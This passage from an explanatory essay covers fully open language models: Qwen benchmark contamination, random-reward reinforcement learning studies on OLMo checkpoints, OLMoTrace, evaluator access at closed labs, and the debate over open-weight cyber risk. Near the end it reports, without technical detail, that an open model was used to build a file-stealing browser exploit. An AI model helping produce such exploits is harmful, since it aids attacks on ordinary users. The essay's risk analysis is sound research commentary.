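Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had already seen the test questions. They showed models the first 60 percent of each question and counted how often the models wrote the rest word for word.

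| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60 percent of the question, against 2.4 percent for Llama. Being good at math doesn't enable a model to guess the exact wording of the rest of a problem. On the two tests from 2025, Qwen did no better than Llama. (Minerva Math is older, so Qwen evidently hadn't memorized every old test.)

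To see whether memorization explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of 1 to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. In separate experiments with 5-step and 10-step problems, they trained Qwen on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Since the answers have many decimals, they gave partial credit for close ones. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

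This fits the memorization account, but long arithmetic problems differ from competition math in other ways besides being new. One difference is that Qwen's next-token predictions were much less confident on the 10-step problems, and according to the clipping argument above, random rewards do little when confidence is low.

Some of the original gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when the question comes in the official chat format, so part of what looks like learning is the model adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar complaint about several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, after finding that the papers' baseline scores differed from official or standardized ones.

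Wu and colleagues made a convincing case that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 without ever seeing that data. That counts against any strong version of Lambert's premise, since weights were enough to expose the problem. But their method can miss questions that a model has seen but doesn't recite, such as paraphrases, so it can't show that a test is uncontaminated. It also can't show directly that contamination caused the gains. That would require training the same model with and without the test problems, then applying random rewards to both. Outsiders can't do this with Qwen, but they can at least try it at a small scale with OLMo.

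### RL Zero and its control experiment

Ai2 built the RL Zero models partly in response to this problem. RL Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, whose pretraining and midtraining data are published. For the math version, Ettinger and colleagues started with four existing collections of problems, then removed problems that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests and those that the base model solved in all eight attempts. After these and other filters, 13,300 problems remained.

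They then repeated the random-reward experiment on their own base model. Scores stayed flat or fell on every test, which they take as evidence that they had removed the overlap. This control needed only the model's weights, but access to the training data lets other people check the conclusion by searching it for the test questions.

The team also used RL Zero to compare midtraining data. One of two early base models had been trained on too few examples of worked reasoning. During reinforcement learning, its answers stayed short, and it never developed behaviors such as backtracking or checking its work. A researcher with only the two models' weights could have seen that one learned to reason at length and the other didn't, but would have had to guess why.

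### What the checkpoints revealed

A later study, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), makes both the contamination account and Ai2's control look less conclusive. Mao, Yu and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout OLMo 2 7B's training and trained each one with reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems, using either correct or random rewards.

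After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct and random rewards each raised accuracy by an average of only about half a point. Near the end of pretraining, at 3.9 trillion tokens, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points to a starting score of 2.5 percent, while random rewards added only 4.3. Five billion tokens into midtraining, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5 percent, but results varied widely, with four of the eight runs ending between 59 and 77.5 percent. Across 12 midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and random rewards added more than 10 points at only three checkpoints.

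So random rewards can produce large gains on problems the model has never seen, even in an OLMo model, though earlier work had found little effect in OLMo models. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, and clipping may not be either. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, propose that random rewards do less damage to accurate models because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao and colleagues tested whether this explanation was enough by training two checkpoints on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the midtraining checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the one from the end of pretraining gained 2.9, so something about the model being trained must matter too.

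Mao and colleagues think that midtraining leaves the model with abilities it doesn't yet use reliably, and that a hint about the task can bring them out. In one experiment, they replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. Accuracy still rose from 20.5 percent to as high as 68.5 percent in some runs. Without the instruction, it never went above 23 percent. OLMo 2's midtraining mix, which anyone can download, includes synthetic math problems, so familiarity with problems of this type is a plausible cause. A researcher could test that by removing those problems and repeating the midtraining.

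Mao and colleagues saw similar stages in Olmo 3 7B, with the large gains from random rewards appearing later in midtraining. Their result makes Ai2's control harder to interpret, though it doesn't contradict it, because the control used different problems. If random rewards can help without any leak, and only in some runs, gains from them are poor evidence of contamination, and a lack of gains is weaker evidence of clean data than it seemed. Searching the data directly is a better check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, calls the question open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

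The study also bears on safety testing. Two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5 percent on arithmetic reached 8.5 and 55 percent in their best runs after the same training with correct rewards. If dangerous abilities behave like arithmetic here, a low score on a safety test may be a poor guide to what a model could do after a bit more training. The study needed intermediate checkpoints because it compares the model at many points in its training. It could have been done without the training data, though explaining the jump at the start of midtraining probably requires both checkpoints and data.

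### Tracing answers to training text

OLMoTrace, a tool that Ai2 released in 2025, can't work without the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it to find passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the steps:

1. Split the answer into tokens.
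2. Starting from each token that begins a word, find the longest run of tokens that appears anywhere in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends so that no match cuts a word in half or includes a delimiter.
4. Discard any match that lies inside a longer one.

The second step uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. A program can search this list by checking the middle entry and discarding half of the remaining entries each time, which takes about 42 rounds for 4 trillion positions. In the survey's example, a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches include "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The tool then retrieves documents that contain the matches and ranks them by relevance.

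A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model wrote it because of the matching document. Common phrases appear in many documents, and a model can take an idea from a source without copying a word. Even small changes can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it fell far behind a rival method, because each new name breaks up the match.

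*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace in alignment research, to study why language models reason differently about moral problems in different languages. Comparing the models' judgments requires only their answers, so weights would have been more than enough for that part. To look for a cause, the study searched OLMo 2 32B's training data for text that matched its answers in English and other languages, which would have been impossible with Qwen or Llama. In every language, only a small share of the text matched. Of the matching tokens, 86 percent were in the model's reasoning, 12 percent in its explanation and about 1 percent in its decision.

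The low overlap is good evidence that the model wasn't reciting moral arguments from its training data. The split between reasoning and decision is less informative, since a decision usually has far fewer tokens to match than the reasoning behind it. The study also suggests that the model draws on its training data differently depending on the language. Word-for-word matching can't establish that, but because the data is public, someone could test it by retraining a small OLMo on a different mix of languages and checking whether its moral judgments change.

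## Disputes over relevance, risk and funding

### Do findings on small models carry over?

The experiments that OLMo makes possible are on fairly small models, the largest of which has 32 billion weights. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), Lambert guessed that leading closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had 3 to 5 trillion, roughly a hundred times as many, though he asked readers not to take the figure as ground truth. If large models learn differently from small ones, even a careful experiment on OLMo may reveal little about the systems that most worry people.

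Lambert concedes much of this for post-training. When he left Ai2, he wrote on Interconnects that fully open recipes were "falling further behind". In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell that November, Lambert (2026) says that post-training, like pretraining in early 2023, is quickly getting too expensive for most groups.

One slide shows how Anthropic and OpenAI together divided their computing, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Pretraining's share fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 55 percent. The figures for later quarters are estimates. Post-training took about a sixth of the training time for the first 32B Olmo 3 Think model. The difference is large, but the comparison is loose because the Olmo figure covers one training run, while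 the labs' figures also include work such as serving users.

The tasks have changed too. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning mostly used problems that a model answers in one go. Lambert shows data from Microsoft AI on a million attempts at tasks, all from one day of a single training run:

| Type of task | Median time per attempt | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Math and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
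| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A university group that has the compute to run many thousands of two-minute attempts probably can't run as many 93-minute ones. A finding about rewards for short math answers also may not hold when the reward comes after 249 turns.

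Training recipes have also become more complicated. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 Think with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. Some developers now train several specialists from a shared SFT model, each in one domain, and then use all of them to train a single student model. The student generates its own answers, and the specialists' predictions show which tokens it should make more or less likely. Xiaomi introduced this method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and the developers of DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra adopted it. Others haven't, at least not in this form. According to Interconnects, the Chinese company Zhipu trained GLM-5 with reasoning, agentic and general reinforcement learning in successive stages.

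According to Lambert, developers still train the specialist models with older methods, so experiments on SFT and RLVR should remain useful for that stage. Those experiments can't show what is lost when one student model learns from many specialists.

Marin, the fully open project that began at Stanford, estimates that its Snowball model is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size (Feuer 2026, *Post-Training in the Open*). Snowball has 67 billion weights and uses 2 billion of them per token. Its average rank on Marin's tests was slightly better than that of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS (8.13 against 8.93, where lower is better), but a difference under 4.14 isn't statistically significant.

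That lag covers only models of Snowball's size, so the gap with the strongest closed models must be greater. In April, Lambert estimated that open-weight models trail closed labs by 6 to 18 months. Adding the two lags would put fully open models 15 to 33 months behind closed labs, but this sum is crude because the estimates compare different kinds of models.

Another cause, besides money for processors, is the lack of public post-training data. In *There is no posttraining data commons*, Hall (2026) points out that pretraining relied on text that people had put online for other reasons, such as Wikipedia articles and forum answers, while post-training needs tasks, which have no comparable public store. Feuer adds that some newer companies buy closed datasets from brokers.

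Still, Snowball suggests that open projects can follow the newer methods, though they lag behind. Marin's team made more than 100 post-trained versions. The one it released has a lineage of 14 models, connected by SFT, RLVR, a preference method and model merging. The team published the data, code and decisions behind each model.

Lambert answers the relevance objection by calling it "very myopic" to think only research inside closed labs matters. He argues that open research supplies the language people use to understand AI, trains the next generation of scientists, and gives unlikely ideas a place to start. The history of the term RLVR, which comes from Tülu 3, supports the first claim. But a field can have influence even if its results don't hold for larger models.

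Whether findings from small models hold for larger ones probably depends on the kind of result. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that Marin's scaling laws can predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 percent, which is reassuring for pretraining research. Reinforcement learning looks much less predictable, since Mao and colleagues found OLMo checkpoints that started with the same arithmetic score and ended with very different ones after the same training. If small models of the same size can differ this much, a 3-trillion-weight model may not respond to rewards as a 7B one does.

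### Evaluators inside closed labs

People who want to know whether Claude is safe can also try to examine Claude itself. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

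Evaluators who study developers' own models avoid the relevance problem, but they need the developers' permission, and there are few of them. Outsiders can download the checkpoints that Mao and colleagues used and try to repeat their work, but they can't repeat METR's work on Claude. A lab also seems unlikely to retrain a frontier model without part of its data just so that an evaluator can see what changes.

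The two approaches would work best together. For example, Mao and colleagues' result is a good reason for an evaluator to ask for a short training run before trusting a low score on a dangerous task. The evaluator can then find out whether the concern applies to a frontier model, which no experiment on OLMo could establish.

### The dispute over misuse

In October 2024 Lambert wrote on Interconnects that many of the harms experts had expected from open models, including disinformation, phishing and biological threats, had been "disproven". A reader objected that the paper Lambert cited showed only that existing studies were too weak to prove the risks. The reader added that good open models had been available for about a year, and that Llama 3 405B might yet be excellent at phone scams with the right finetuning and a voice model. The reader was right. Weak evidence of harm was a decent reason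 not to restrict the models of 2024, but it couldn't show that later ones would be safe.

The dispute became more concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and gave only a few partners access because the model was so good at hacking. Some people feared that an open-weight equivalent would arrive before developers could fix vulnerable software. Lambert replied that they were using a specific danger to argue against open models in general, and that similar fears about GPT-2 and GPT-4 had passed.

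He also argued that an attacker needs hardware to run the model and software that lets it use tools, as well as the weights. Lambert guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion weights and need on the order of 100 H100 processors, at around $10,000 a day. Most people who could download it would be unable to afford that, but a government or a successful criminal gang easily could.

Lambert was less confident than in 2024. He called Mythos a harder case than the earlier ones and accepted that the risk of cyberattacks might make it "morally grey" to release models above some level of ability. He wanted people to measure the hacking abilities of open models, study Mythos's effects independently and, if necessary, regulate specific abilities. He also suggested that organizations could use strong open models to secure their own software, and he objected to leaving the security of essential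 infrastructure to one private company.

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a case for limits on the company's website. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, whether or not they publish the weights. His second is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems. On this second point, he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because it is very hard to add safeguards or monitor use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

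Amodei says he has never wanted a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models built by startups and universities, an exemption that would presumably cover OLMo.

Lambert and Amodei agree on more than the title of Lambert's post suggests. Both oppose a general ban, and both would consider what a model can do. They differ on whether to require tests before release and whether wide access helps defenders. Amodei thinks it could easily help attackers more. In his example, biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. This argument is weaker for software, where developers can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

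Both sides have commercial interests. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), dozens of technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government to leave open-weight AI unrestricted. Anthropic, the most prominent company that didn't sign, sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to people who train and run open ones.

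A partial test came that autumn. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in August, matches Mythos's hacking ability. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence of new harm and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if an open-weight Mythos had been available in April. After he wrote this, a wave of critical vulnerabilities appeared in widely used software, including the programming language PHP.

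In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by that judgment but admits he is nervous about it. He still thinks some people exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". But he doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software.

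The Next Web reported that October, in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, that researchers had found the PHP flaws with OpenAI and Google models, so the flaws aren't good evidence against open weights. A test by the research group Epoch AI is more worrying. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert responds that finding an exploit is only one step of an attack, since the attacker still has to plant the website. That is true, but criminals are already good at getting people to open links. A couple of months without a disaster is some evidence for Lambert's view, though attacks can take longer than that to prepare or discover.

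The law firm Mishcon de Reya, discussing an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that how close a model's dangerous abilities are to the frontier matters more than whether its weights are open. It adds that withholding weights hinders less capable attackers but does little against those who can train or steal a model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk after developers lose control of the weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

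### What data and code add to the risk

The arguments above are about weights, and OLMo's own weights give attackers little extra help, because someone who wants malicious code would do better with a stronger open-weight model. The reader who corrected Lambert in 2024 also made this point.

Attackers could also use the data and code to learn how to train a dangerous model or improve an existing one. In the Mythos post, Lambert guessed that most of the hacking ability could come from making a model superhuman at coding, which developers can work on with public data such as GitHub. If he is right, a very good public recipe for training coding models would also provide most of what is needed to train hacking models, even if it contained no hacking examples.

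For Olmo 3 this added risk looks small. Its recipe produced a model weaker at programming than Qwen 3, and other developers had already published the main methods. But Lambert and the Marin team want open recipes to catch up, and the risk would grow if they did. The claim that fully open releases add little danger depends partly on their being behind, so each new recipe needs its own assessment.

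Publishing training data can also make a model easier to oversee. A regulator can search Olmo 3's training text for instructions on making weapons, and a researcher can remove that text, retrain the model, and test which questions it can no longer answer correctly.

### Who pays

Ai2 has to pay for much more than the $2.75 million of processor time used for Olmo 3, and it doesn't fund itself by selling the model. Lambert's ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a memo from August 2025, makes a national case for US investment in open models. He raised a similar concern in his farewell post, writing that research concentrates where ideas are accessible and that China could be its global home within a few years.

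Interconnects' *What I've been building* describes a follow-up report that tracks downloads of each model. The report's Relative Adoption Metric compares new models with earlier ones of similar size, and a score above 1 means a model is on course to be among the ten most downloaded ever in its size class. Most of the recent models Lambert uses to illustrate the metric are Chinese.

These figures are a better argument for investing in American open-weight models than for OLMo. The post's examples of American success include GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 4, neither of which is fully open. The US could therefore win back downloads without publishing any more training data.

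Lambert also has interests in this market. He advises Arcee AI, an American company that trains open-weight models and could benefit from such investment. He also advises Mercor, which recruits experts to produce post-training data for AI labs, the kind of data that Hall says the public lacks.

Ai2's position weakened in 2026. Microsoft hired its chief executive and at least ten of its staff, and its funder turned toward applied projects. Lambert had written in 2024 that a handful of people drove most of the progress on OLMo, so losing ten could have a disproportionate effect. His farewell post mentions a "rebuild" but also says that plenty of resources remain.

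In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced a $152 million program that supports Ai2 in building fully open models for science. That is about 55 times the cost of repeating the training of Olmo 3 32B, but much of the money will go to salaries, experiments and larger models.

### What continued

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 called its commitment to accessible research "unchanged" and began a week of four open releases. The first was a set of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a successor to Pythia, whose largest version scores around chance on MMLU. The Olmicro models come with training data, code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Most of their layers are recurrent, meaning they carry forward a compact summary of earlier text, which saves memory on long documents.

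The smallest Olmicro model takes about a day to pretrain on one machine with eight processors, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. Olmicro 2.7B averages 56.5 on Ai2's test suite, close to the 56.7 of SmolLM3 3B, which was trained on more than twice as many tokens. A trend fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. Olmicro is therefore a good tool for controlled experiments on a university budget, but it does not narrow the gap with frontier models.

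Marin, by contrast, grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year, according to Hall. It is now part of Open Athena, a nonprofit founded in 2024. In August 2026 it began training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active per token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that pretraining on 18 trillion tokens finished on 5 November, nearly four weeks before the date Open Athena had given.

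The model has almost 17 times as many weights as Olmo 3 32B but uses fewer weights per token. Based on active weights and tokens, its pretraining took a little over twice as much computation, which is a real increase but a smaller one than its total size suggests.

Marin published a forecast of the result before training and a live record of the run. Dial also describes problems that came up in preparation, which outsiders can't learn about from finished weights. In one small test model, raising the learning rate of a single component by 20 percent increased the largest spike in the training signal from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. One of the run's stated goals was to provide a base for SFT and reinforcement learning, so it could help reduce the post-training lag, but pretraining alone doesn't eliminate it.

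Nvidia money supports both the NSF program and, through the Huangs' foundation, Marin's largest run. Google donated the processors used for Marin's earlier models. These gifts make independent research possible but leave it reliant on companies with a stake in AI, which is awkward for a movement that wants scientists not to depend on them.

Lambert is now executive director of Trillium Labs, his nonprofit for open post-training. In November Lambert listed six questions that he thinks researchers neglect:

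- how to design the software around a model
- how training shapes a model's character
- how to build open environments for reinforcement learning
- how to control the length of reasoning
- how reinforcement learning scales
- how groups of models scale

A small lab could study character or reasoning length with existing models. Finding out how reinforcement learning scales will require many runs of increasing size. Lambert wrote in the same post that it isn't clear how the field will keep paying for new generations of open models.
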